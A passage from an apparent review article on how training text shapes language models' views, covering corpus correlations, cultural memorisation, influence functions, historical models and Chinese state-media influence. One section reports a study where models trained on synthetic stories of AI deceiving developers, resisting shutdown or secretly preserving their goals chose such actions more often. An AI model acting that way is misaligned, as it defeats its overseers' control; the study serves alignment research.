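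A model's answers can correlate with corpora it is not known to have trained on, which weakens the method. Algebra predicts this problem for Falcon 2, and it appears directly in the data for other models. Six of the eight models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemma, correlated significantly with Dolma, RedPajama and a third corpus called OSCAR. OpenAI has not disclosed what GPT-4o trained on, so nobody outside the company can compare it with its own corpus. Xu and colleagues suggest that models match these corpora because the corpora have similar leanings. Another concern is that Llama 3 70B both rated the documents and was one of the models tested.

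The gap between web text and public opinion is still evidence against the idea that a model trained on enough web text will end up with roughly the opinions of the population. The people who write at length about a Supreme Court case are presumably lawyers, campaigners and reporters, and someone who holds a view on lethal injection but never writes about it has no direct effect on the corpus. The models' answers resemble web text in general more than they resemble poll results, whatever the cause.

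### Gender stereotypes and national dishes

Images allow a comparison across thousands of words. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the apparent gender of nearly 200 million figures in a collection of 400 million captioned pictures from Common Crawl. For each of 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", they calculated how often the matching pictures showed women, and compared this with how strongly CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, associated the word with women. A linear fit explained 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's associations, depending on the test pictures, and about 64% of the variation in pictures generated by Stable Diffusion. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired these words with people who weren't white. The gender results are much better evidence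 than eight policies can provide, because the words differ widely in how often they appear with women. But Stable Diffusion had trained on parts of a larger, related collection, and the fit was about as good as for CLIP, so even here a match doesn't require exactly the right dataset.

Researchers can compare culture-specific answers in more detail, because they can search the corpus for the things a model names. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) had the first Olmo model complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". They collected 300 completions for each of 110 cultures, and did the same for clothing. They then searched Dolma for the foods and clothes the model had named.

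Their method, MEMOed, counts a document as evidence for a link between, for example, India and biryani if it mentions both close together and mentions India at least as often as all other cultures combined. A document with at least half as many mentions of India as of the other cultures also counts if the two words are within about two sentences of each other. The method divides the number of such documents by the number that mention biryani, and repeats this for every culture for which the model produced the dish. If one culture's share is at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average, the team calls the link "memorised". Biryani passes this test for India, but roast turkey, which the model also produced for many cultures, doesn't pass it for any of them.

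By this measure, 46% of the 2,370 foods and 26% of the 1,002 items of clothing were memorised for at least one culture. Cultures mentioned in more documents tended to have more memorised items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Only 45 of the 110 cultures had any memorised clothing.

The 46% figure counts each food once, however often the model named it. When every response is counted, memorised foods made up only 4.1% of the food responses on average, and memorised clothes 0.8% of the clothing responses. Generic items such as chicken or jeans, which the model produced for more than half of all cultures, made up 79% of the responses about food and 91% of those about clothing. Nearly all the generic clothes were at least a thousand times as common in Dolma as the memorised ones. The model also gave poorly documented cultures the emblems of better documented ones,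 for example by naming kimonos as Korean clothing. Mexico had the highest share of memorised food responses, at 42%, while Trinidad had none.

No value in a set of only six or seven can reach the threshold of 2.6 standard deviations above the average, however lopsided the set is, so a food that the model produced for six or seven cultures can't count as memorised. For foods produced for five cultures or fewer, the team used a different, much more lenient rule. The percentages would probably shift under another definition, but chicken and jeans would still dominate.

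The label "memorised" is also based only on the text. Li and colleagues didn't remove the documents about biryani and retrain the model to see whether the dish disappeared from its answers. The method doesn't account for who wrote the documents, either.

Frequency can also mislead in the opposite direction. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) collected 58,086 names of Arab and Western people, places, dishes and other things, in both Arabic and English, and asked models to find them in passages. When the passages were in Arabic, Llama 3.3 70B found 80.7% of Arab places and 95.6% of Western ones, a gap of about 15 percentage points. In English, it found 98.6% and 99.9%, a gap of about 1 point.

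A lack of text about Arab places does not seem to be the only cause of the models' errors. Models struggled with very rare names, but their accuracy also fell on Arab names that appeared more than a million times in mC4, a multilingual web corpus. Many of these names are also ordinary Arabic words. For example, the name of the dish makloube is spelled the same as the word for "flipped". Western names written in Arabic letters seldom have a second meaning. Among the most common Arab place names, the largest models found about 70% of those with another meaning and nearly 90% of the others.

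Two more factors make this worse. Persian, Urdu and several other languages also use Arabic script, so a Moroccan town's name can match the Persian word for "weight". Very common words are also stored as single tokens. Models did worst on names that were a single token, presumably because the town and the everyday word then share that token and only context can separate them. Models with very large Arabic vocabularies, which have more such tokens, did worse than those with medium ones.

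Naous and Xu estimated frequencies from mC4 because the models' own corpora are secret, and their task tests recognition of names, not opinions. Still, their results suggest that a shortage of non-Western text doesn't explain every Western tilt. The name of the dish makloube, for example, also means "flipped" in Arabic, and adding more Arabic text would not remove that ambiguity.

### Tracing an answer to particular documents

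All of these studies compare totals. Identifying the documents behind a particular answer would be more convincing. The simplest way to look for them is to search the corpus for phrases from the answer. OLMoTrace, a tool built on the Infini-gram index, does this for Olmo models. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used it on an Olmo model's reasoning about moral questions in six languages and found that the mix of sources varied with the language. The paper acknowledges that a match may show where the model learned to phrase moral arguments rather than where it learned the moral view. For example, a model could learn its view of lying from a thousand novels and its wording from sample chatbot answers, and the search would return the sample answers.

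Influence functions try to measure effect instead of resemblance. They estimate how much worse a model would become at predicting a given answer if one document had been missing from its training. Measuring this directly would require retraining the model once per document. An influence function approximates it with calculus:

influence of document z on answer q = (gradient for q)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient for z)

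A gradient is a list of numbers that shows which way each of the model's parameters would have to move to change the model's prediction of a text. If the gradients for the document and the answer point the same way, the product is positive and the document probably helped the model produce the answer. H, the Hessian, describes how strongly the training data as a whole constrain each parameter.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, with gradients of (2, 1) for the document and (1, 3) for the answer. Multiplying the two gradients for each parameter and adding the products gives (2 × 1) + (1 × 3) = 5. If the data constrain the second parameter ten times as strongly as the first, the document can't have moved that parameter much, so the second product shrinks from 3 to 0.3 and the influence is 2.3.

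Real models have billions of parameters, so researchers have to approximate the Hessian. The theory also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the prediction error, but developers rarely train language models that far. Even an exact calculation would miss some group effects. If ten thousand documents express the same view of welfare, each has almost no influence because removing it alone changes almost nothing, but together they may determine the model's answer.

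Until recently, nobody had systematically checked whether the highest-scoring documents are relevant. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did so in *Under the Influence*, using pairs of small models. They trained one model in each pair on the whole corpus and the other on the same corpus without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. If only the first model learned it, they could be fairly confident that the model had learned it from the removed sentences. They then tested whether three versions of influence functions would rank those sentences near the top.

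| What the model had learned | Removed sentences among the ten highest-ranked (best result) |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words like "anymore" that need a negative | 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, such as which country a city is in | 35% |

Many of the other high-ranking sentences were related to the target. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "himself". For facts, the top sentences were often less closely related. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of them mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both.

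Keyword search, a decades-old method that ranks sentences by the words they share with the query, found the "himself" sentences every time. It beat influence functions on that pattern, though they require far more computation. It matched the best influence function on questions and did worse on the other patterns.

The percentages in the table also come from favourable conditions. The team ranked sentences by how much more they influenced the right version of a test sentence than the wrong one, which requires having both versions. For two of the four grammatical patterns, ranking by influence on the right version alone wasn't enough. Facts were hard to isolate, since removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by less than 4 percentage points. The models were trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, about a thousandth of Olmo 3's mix, and the results may differ at larger scales. Sindlinger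 and colleagues cite earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, where documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in 30% to 55% of cases.

The evaluation didn't cover political or moral opinions, and there is little reason to expect better results on them. Some sentences in the training text directly state a fact about Paris, but a model's support for a larger welfare state could come from news reports, novels, forum arguments and party manifestos, most of which never state that position outright. A ranked list of influential documents is a reasonable place to start, but researchers still have to remove those documents, retrain the model and see whether its answer changes.

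## Experiments that change what a model is trained on

Researchers can test whether some text shaped a model's answers by training one model with the text and another without it, then comparing the two. This takes a lot of computing. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared four mid-sized models, and each training run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

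Some experiments use less compute by starting from a finished model and continuing its training on chosen text, such as one group's forum posts. Because the model was already trained on much of the web, these experiments show whether extra text can change a model, but not how the original text shaped it.

### Stories about good and bad AI

Tice and colleagues tested whether a model behaves the way its training text describes AI systems behaving. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained the baseline model on ordinary web text. For a second model, they used a blocklist to remove the roughly 9% of documents that discussed AI or portrayed fictional machines such as HAL 9000 as evil, and repeated other documents to keep the total amount of text the same.

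The other two models trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which language models wrote in styles such as news articles, research papers and film plots. One model's documents described AI systems behaving badly, for example by deceiving their developers or resisting shutdown, while the other's described AI systems behaving well in similar situations.

The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an AI assistant one good and one bad course of action. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

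| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that guesses will choose the bad action half the time, so the baseline's 45% is close to guessing. The rise to 51% may only mean that the model became less decided. It could also be chance, because the team's error bars cover different prompt wordings but not repeated training runs. Neither explanation can account for the drop from 45% to 9%. That drop was about as large on questions with no matching documents, so the model had evidently learned something more general than the answers to particular questions.

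The model trained without text about AI gives the best evidence on the effect of ordinary human writing, because it differed from the baseline only in the removal of real web pages. It chose the bad action 14 to 18 percentage points less often than the baseline. What people write about AI seems to affect how a model acts when told that it is an AI. But the blocklist also removed neutral and favourable writing about AI, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of gloomy stories.

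The team got most of the benefit even when it added the stories of good AI only during the last tenth of training. A document's influence may therefore depend on when it appears in training, which a group's share of the whole corpus doesn't capture. Some of the difference also remained after all four models went through the same post-training. A later section covers how far such effects last in general.

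This is the strongest evidence so far that pretraining text can change a model's choices. It provides little evidence about whose text matters, because language models wrote all of the added documents and the experiment varied only the content. If the result carries over to human groups, a group would influence a model to the extent that the group's writing on a subject differs in content from everyone else's.

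### Adding a second language to English

Changing the language of the training text also changes who wrote it, since most people who write in Persian don't write in Dutch. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 models of 310 million parameters each to test whether learning a second language changes how a model represents English concepts. The second language was Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

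A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. The spaces of separately trained models are oriented differently, so the team rotated one model's space until 3,000 common English words lined up as closely as possible with the same words in the other model. It then measured where each of 1,000 other concepts, such as "wedding dress", fell along 50 lines between opposites, such as white and red or individual and collective.

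Two English-only models also disagree somewhat if they start from different random numbers. The team subtracted this ordinary disagreement:

effect of the second language = (disagreement between the bilingual and English-only models) − (average disagreement between English-only models)

The effect was above zero for all eight languages in all four versions of the comparison. The median was 0.18 in the version with the tightest control on English, where both models were trained on about 50 million tokens of English from separate sets of documents and the bilingual model was trained on another 50 million tokens in its second language. When the English-only model trained for as long in total as the bilingual one, the median was 0.32 with separate English documents and 0.53 with shared ones.

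The extra disagreement was close to zero in the models' first representation of each word and largest in their middle layers, where the representation also reflects the word's context. Two models can therefore look alike on common words but relate other concepts differently.

These numbers count movement in any direction, so they don't show that the model trained on Chinese moved towards views common in China. The same English concept could move towards either end of a line depending on the second language. The team also can't tell what causes the movement. Related meanings may compete for the same parameters, in which case adding half a corpus of computer code to the English might shift the concepts too.

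Mukherjee and colleagues warn that they measured internal representations, not what the models write. A shift in where "wedding dress" lies between white and red may not change the models' answers. They also trained only one model per language in each bilingual condition, so the estimates for single languages are uncertain.

### Models that have read only old text

Training a model on text from another century changes both who wrote the text and what opinions it contains. Talkie, the model that gave pious and patriotic answers in The Economist's test, is one of the largest such models. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report in *Introducing talkie* that it has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court rulings. They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, the open web corpus described earlier,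 using the same design and amount of computing.

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of Talkie's attitudes, comparing them with those of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers turned twelve old survey questions into unfinished sentences that called for a moral verdict, on topics including contraception, the death penalty and paid work by married women. They sampled each model's answer to each sentence 25 times and generally used the most common verdict.

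The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve questions. Talkie, for example, called interracial marriage "unsuccessful". The gap is partly due to how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted contested moral issues and picked some because public opinion had changed so much. GPT-5.5 also avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 trial answers, so the researchers made it choose between a positive and a negative verdict.

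The researchers compared Talkie's verdicts with the oldest available polls. Eight of the sentences came from questions that Gallup first asked between the 1930s and the 1960s, and Talkie agreed with the public on five of them. Random guessing would match the public on at least five 36% of the time, so this is little evidence that Talkie's opinions match those of the public, although some of the polls date from decades after its training text ends.

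GPT-5.5 is also a poor comparison for isolating the effect of the text, because it differs from Talkie in size, post-training and much else. Yakura and colleagues suggest comparing Talkie with its modern twin instead. Levine and colleagues tested the twins on language, arithmetic and general knowledge, but nobody seems to have asked both the same moral questions. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because much of Talkie's text contains scanning errors and the two corpora cover different subjects.

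In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did compare the twins directly, but on how well they fit the writing of the period. They took 866 questions from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930, and checked how often a model gave the authentic answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. They also tested Qwen 2.5, a modern model with 7 billion parameters, before and after further training on period text.

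| Model | Missing phrases and sentences | Longer passages | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| Talkie's modern twin | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 8.6% | 9.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 after further training | 36.2% | 14.9% | 34.4% |

Changing the corpus roughly doubled the scores in the first two columns. Style probably explains much of this increase, because a modern model may assign a higher probability to a wrong answer in modern English than to a right one in Victorian English. Further training brought Qwen's scores close to Talkie's on short gaps in a text, but left a larger difference on longer passages, where the answer had to suit a particular kind of writer. It may be easier to teach an already trained model a period's phrasing than its points of view, but Talkie is also nearly twice Qwen's size, which may account for some of the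 difference.

An earlier study, *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), tentatively concluded that simulating historical perspectives reliably might require pretraining on period prose. Results from newer commercial models complicate that conclusion. When Underwood and colleagues let models write freely, GPT-6 Astra scored 71 out of 100 on longer passages and the chat version of Talkie scored 33. The modern models still tended to caricature the past, for example by making female characters exaggeratedly pious. But evidently a model can learn to imitate views that it would not express unprompted, so its default answers don't show everything it learned from its training text.

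Other historical models add little evidence on attitudes:

- Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on a corpus of 54 billion tokens. They tested its knowledge and its language skills, but not its opinions.
- Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained three models of 47 to 349 million parameters on 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918. They reproduced the prejudices of the period, including antisemitic ones.
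- *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese and states that it reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy, which many people would find offensive today.

Kocur tried to estimate how often the largest Polish model produced prejudiced text when the prompt named no ethnic, national or religious group. The model mentioned such a group in 320 of 2,577 continuations, or 12.4%. Kocur read 32 of the 320 and judged three to be prejudiced. If those 32 are typical, about 1.2% of all continuations were prejudiced, but with so few read, the true figure could plausibly be from 0.4% to 3%. Kocur didn't run the same test on a modern Polish model, so even a precise figure wouldn't show how much the old text contributed.

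Modern text also gets into these corpora. Talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany, and the 1913 model learned about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced the 1913 model's error to a volume dated by the year its series began. They note that modern social values could also have leaked in and would be harder to detect than modern events. Post-training added more modern influence to Talkie, since Levine and colleagues used one Claude model to judge its answers and another to write practice conversations with it.

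All of these models learned from writing that someone published and then kept. Yakura and colleagues warn that archives over-represent literate people with ties to institutions, and that digitisation can make this worse. In the 1913 model's corpus, 97.7% of the tokens come from books in Harvard's library. Trial records from the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, preserve some ordinary people's speech, but they make up only 0.07% of the tokens. In the Polish corpus, one institution digitised four fifths of the text.

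A historical model's opinions therefore can't represent those of everyone alive at the time. Many of the women whose paid work Talkie was asked to judge would never have published an opinion on it.

### Further training on one group's text

The second design is much cheaper, and researchers have used it for years. Feng and colleagues (2023) further trained language models on left-leaning and right-leaning news and Reddit posts. The models' answers to political questions mostly shifted toward the political leaning of the text, but usually not far.

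OpinionGPT (2024) applied the idea to demographic groups. Its developers collected posts from Reddit forums where people put questions to members of a particular group, such as r/AskAGerman. They used each group's posts to train an adapter, a small set of additional weights that changes a model's behaviour without altering the original ones. The eleven adapters cover gender, age, region and political outlook.

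*Beyond Marginal Distributions* tested ten of these adapters in January 2026, all built on phi-3, a small Microsoft model. The researchers compared each adapter with plain phi-3 and with phi-3 prompted to answer as a member of the group. Each of the 21 versions answered 193 questions from the World Values Survey 500 times each, giving about two million answers in all.

On single questions, the adapters matched the distribution of each group's answers more closely than the prompts did. The researchers then checked whether answers to different questions were related in the models as they are in people. For example, if groups that value family highly also tend to respect authority, the average answers to those two questions are correlated. The researchers compared the correlations in the models' answers with those in the survey for all 18,528 pairs of the 193 questions. Neither the adapters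 nor the prompts fully reproduced the human pattern.

However, each correlation is calculated from the averages of only ten groups, and these groups overlap. A German woman over 30, for example, belongs to three of them. The models also produced every answer separately, so no simulated person answered both the question about family and the one about authority. The test can therefore show whether opinions correlate across groups, but not within individuals.

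It is also hard to tell how much of the adapters' advantage came from whose posts they were trained on, because training on any Reddit posts might make a model's answers more varied and more like people's. Testing whether the German adapter matches Germans better than the Latin American adapter does would help show this.

The forums are also an imperfect source of group opinion. People who answer foreigners' questions on r/AskAGerman are an unusual sample of Germans. Older people are especially hard to represent this way, since only 3% of Americans aged 65 and over in the Pew survey described earlier said they used Reddit.

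### Which kinds of writing move a model

Two groups could write equal amounts about a subject and still affect a model differently if one argues and the other describes. Brazilek and Dunn (2026) tested this in *Assert, don't describe* with short passages about animal welfare. They wrote matched pairs that shared a topic and were meant to differ in one feature, such as emotional language or the use of "I". For each of ten features, they trained one copy of a model on 100 passages with the feature and another copy on 100 passages without it. They repeated this five times with different random seeds, using Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion).

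They measured the effect with 50 questions about animals, each with two prepared answers. One favoured animal welfare, and the other acknowledged the concern but reached a different conclusion. The two used nearly the same vocabulary, so a model couldn't pick the first just because it had become used to words about animals. The score is the difference between the average log-probability per token of the two answers:

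preference = (log-probability of the pro-welfare answer) − (log-probability of the other answer)

Before the extra training, Llama's preference was 0.774, which means a token in the pro-welfare answer was on average about 2.2 times (e^0.774) as probable as one in the other answer. The table shows the preference after training on passages with a feature minus the preference after training on passages without it.

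| Feature | Llama (1 billion parameters) | Mistral (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotional words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| First person | +0.003 (not significant) | Not significant |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

Passages that made firm assertions strengthened the preference relative to their counterparts, while hedged or vividly descriptive ones weakened it. Using "I" made no measurable difference. Of these experiments, the test of "I" comes closest to varying the speaker while keeping the content the same, though it changes only the grammar, not the speaker's identity.

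The effects are small, and most change the strength of a preference rather than reverse it. Both models already preferred the pro-welfare answer to 48 of the 50 questions before the extra training. Llama's preference rose to 0.891 after passages with moral vocabulary and fell to about 0.717 after the neutral versions, so part of the gap comes from neutral text weakening an existing preference. Most of the Llama models ended with a weaker preference than they started with.

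The matched pairs also differ in more than style. In one pair, the first passage says there is a moral duty to free trapped animals because leaving them is cruel, while the second says a protocol requires freeing them because they cause obstruction and contamination. These are different reasons, so the "vocabulary" effect comes partly from what the passages argue.

Still, the results give some reason to doubt that a group's share of the text measures its influence. The London press officer's article set out a minister's case for abolishing export quotas, while the coffee growers might write about the same policy by describing a bad harvest and a late payment. If the pattern holds beyond animal welfare, the minister's confident claims would influence a model more than the same number of words from the growers.

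### How much a small group could matter

All of these experiments used doses far more concentrated than most groups' writing is in a web corpus.

| Experiment | Parameters | Text that varied | Share of the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories about AI | 6.9 billion | 5.5 billion tokens | About 1% |
| Second language | 310 million | About 50 million tokens | 50% |
| Talkie and its twin | 13 billion | The entire corpus | 100% |
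| Animal-welfare passages | 1 billion and 7 billion | About 14,000 characters | 100% of the added training |

By comparison, the dialect classifier labelled 0.07% of C4 as African American English. The share of synthetic stories about AI was about 14 times as large. Nobody has shown that influence is proportional to share. If it were, 0.07% of the training text would have shifted the answers by about 2.5 percentage points instead of 36. But the first few thousand documents on a subject might produce most of the effect, or a small share might have no effect until it passed some threshold.

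The absolute amount of text may matter more than the share, in which case even small groups write enough text to have an effect. In a mix the size of Olmo 3's, 0.07% is about 4 billion tokens, roughly three quarters of the 5.5 billion tokens of stories that Tice and colleagues added to a model's training.

Tice and colleagues aimed thousands of documents at each situation in their test, whereas a real group also writes about football, recipes and work. A group's share of the text on a given subject is therefore probably a better guide to its influence than its share of the corpus. Suppose a group writes 4 billion tokens, of which one in 1,000 is about coffee exports, and everyone else writes 5.9 trillion, of which one in 100,000 is about coffee exports. The group then supplies 4 million of the 63 million tokens on the subject, or about 6%, although it wrote only 0.07% of the corpus. Its share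 of the text on another subject, such as gun control, might be close to zero.

Model size adds further uncertainty. The five largest effects of the animal-welfare passages on Llama were all smaller on Mistral, which suggests that a larger model is harder to influence with the same few passages. But Mohri and colleagues found that large models could benefit from unfiltered text when small ones couldn't, so a larger model may also learn more from writing that is rare in its corpus. None of the experiments tested a model close to the size of the leading commercial ones.

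A better experiment would mix real writing by a known group into a corpus at several shares, such as 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, to show how influence changes with the share. Comparison models would get the same amount of text on the same subjects by other people, which would separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of its subject. The researchers would repeat each training run several times. The closest experiment so far, covered in the next section, trained Llama 2, an older Meta model, on articles from Chinese state media.

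## Chinese state media traced from web text to chatbot answers

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the Chinese government's messages from web pages into a training corpus and looked for their effects in commercial chatbots' answers. Their *Nature* paper, *State media control influences large language models*, is the fullest attempt so far to connect one powerful source of text to the opinions that models express.

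The team started with two collections of what it calls state-coordinated media. The larger has 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that probably followed a script from the central government, according to earlier work by some of the same researchers. Both party and commercial newspapers ran these articles, which means many readers can't have known where the words came from. The other collection has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought" and carries approved news.

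### Official wording in a web corpus

The researchers first compared both collections with CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl that has 189 million documents in Chinese. They split each document into overlapping sequences of five words and scored pairs of documents by cosine similarity. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the score is:

similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in the article × sequences on the web page)

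Suppose a scripted article has 500 sequences, a web page has 2,000, and they share 200. The score is 200/√(500 × 2,000), or 0.2, the lowest score the team counted as a match. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that in 85.6% of the pairs, one text had copied the other or both had copied a common source. The other assistant's figure was 94.8%.

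About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents in the corpus, or 1.64%, matched, meaning that they share long stretches of wording with state-coordinated media. Pages about football or the weather matched at roughly that rate. Among pages with political keywords, such as the names of leaders and party bodies, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword.

Princeton SPIA (2026), the public affairs school at one of the authors' universities, reports that state text was 41 times as common as Chinese Wikipedia entries. The comparison is a little unfair because the team found the state text by its wording and the Wikipedia pages by their web addresses. When the team searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, 0.13% of the documents matched, so state text was still about 12 times as common.

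Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a known government domain or one of 3,383 Chinese news websites. The sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer, and one for reading fiction. The list of sites is incomplete, so 12.2% is probably somewhat too low, but an audit that looked for state media by website would still miss most of the matching documents. It would also collect many pages that don't match, since the published rates imply that only about 2.6% of the pages on the listed sites do.

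Most of the matching pages share passages with an official article but differ elsewhere, often because the page combines several unrelated items. Waight and colleagues think the main cause is the spread of standard official language across the Chinese internet, and that newspapers' printing of government scripts is a less common one. A match doesn't show that the page's author agrees with the official text, since a page that quoted a long official statement in order to attack it would also count.

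The collections cover only part of what the Chinese state publishes. The team found higher match rates for every keyword when it searched instead for 7.2 million articles from Xinhua, the state news agency, and nearly 90,000 transcripts of state television news.

### Phrases that models complete from memory

Companies don't publish their training text, so the team looked for signs of it in their models. It picked the 1,000 20-word phrases most distinctive of state-coordinated media and the 1,000 most distinctive of other Chinese web text. It then gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each phrase and compared the models' endings with the real ones. The team counted a phrase as memorised if changing fewer than 40% of the characters would turn the model's ending into the real one.

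Excluding the phrases they refused to complete, the models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases. These rates were at least as high as those for the ordinary phrases, which included the copyright disclaimers that websites put under reprinted articles.

A model can sometimes complete a phrase correctly because there is only one natural way to end it. To test for this, the researchers looked up how each opening continued in a sample of 9.5 million Chinese documents. Only 6% of the state openings always continued the same way, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones. The state phrases were therefore harder to guess, which makes memorization the better explanation.

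This is good evidence that the models trained on stock official phrases, but weaker evidence that they trained on any particular article, because a slogan about Xi's leadership can appear on thousands of pages. The team also tested random three-sentence passages from widely printed scripted articles, and the models reproduced some of those too. *Memorization Evidence*, on the project's website, repeats the test with newer models and reports higher rates for newer and larger ones. Memorising a slogan doesn't show that a model favours the government that wrote it, since models also memorise copyright disclaimers.

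### Three kinds of Chinese training text

To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers continued the pretraining of the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which had seen very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on three sets of text:

- scripted news articles
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
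- general Chinese web text from CulturaX, matched by length, without documents that resembled state-coordinated media

Each copy trained on up to 64,000 examples of at most 512 tokens. The team then used the same set of mostly English instructions to teach every copy, plus one with no extra Chinese training, to answer questions. For each of 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese, GPT-4o compared the answers and chose the one more favourable to China.

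After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, or at most 3.3 million tokens, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. All three kinds of text raised favourability, scripted news the most. The table paraphrases each copy's answer to one of the questions at the end of training.

| Extra training text | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
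| General Chinese web text | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it has a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democratic country |

The experiment would be hard to interpret without all three sets. Scripted news alone could not rule out that any Chinese text would have the same effect, perhaps because people who write in Chinese tend to view China more favourably. The general web text shows that Chinese text in general accounts for some of the increase, and the other newspaper articles show how much comes from state-controlled news about similar subjects. The remaining difference is the best estimate of what the scripts add, although two sets of articles on topics as broad as "business and finance" could also differ in other ways.

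The 80% measures how often the trained model's answer was more favourable, not by how much. A model that became very slightly more favourable on every question would score 100%. The team therefore also had GPT-4o judge each answer on its own, and scripted news again had the largest effect. Individual answers did not always fit this pattern. Asked whether Chinese local elections are fair, the copy trained on general web text said they are and described a multi-party system, while the copy trained on other state-controlled news listed several unfair rules.

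The effect was strongest when the questions were in Chinese. It carried over to Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some tokens with Chinese. It was weaker in languages such as Spanish and Russian. The main results were similar for the later Llama 3.1.

In a peer review report published by Nature, an anonymous referee objected that commercial models don't train on such concentrated propaganda, because a company's corpus mixes official text with neutral and critical writing. Waight and colleagues agree that the experiment shows only a plausible mechanism. They add that the state text came late in their model's training, which probably increased its influence. But they point out that official text makes up a large share of the corpus's text on sensitive political subjects, so the concentration they used is less unrealistic than the 1.64% figure suggests.

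### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models learned from the same kind of text, they should be more favourable to China's government when a user writes in Chinese. The team registered this prediction in advance, then asked GPT-3.5 about leaders, institutions and political systems in Chinese and English. It translated the answers so that both answers in each pair were in the same language. Nine research assistants then chose the answer that reflected better on its subject, without knowing which language each was originally written in.

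For questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For other countries, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. That average includes some questions where the assistants leaned clearly towards the Chinese answer and others where they leaned clearly towards the English one.

The researchers then used language models as judges for a larger set of 828 questions about six countries. The table shows the results for China.

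| Model | Answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

Within each company, the larger model had the larger gap. Several were also more favourable in Chinese to Russia and North Korea, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. Using models as judges is risky, especially as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o judged their own answers, but a correction based on human labels barely changed the estimates.

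People rarely ask a chatbot outright whether Xi Jinping is a dictator, so the team repeated the test with questions from real users. It used 822 WildChat prompts that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party, and another 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. WildChat is a collection of conversations that people agreed to share in exchange for free use of ChatGPT. Every model was again more favourable in Chinese.

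The team added the other two sites because a referee doubted that WildChat's users were typical. The researchers estimate that only 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat began with a prompt about Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 of these, 46 users wanted the model to write something, such as a school essay, and 29 wanted an answer to a question. The essays may matter more, since students hand them in and other people read them.

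### Press freedom in 37 countries

The last study tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. It covers 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Poland and Iceland, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. There, a government's control of the press can affect most of the text in the language. Spanish would be a poor test because no single government controls most Spanish-language media.

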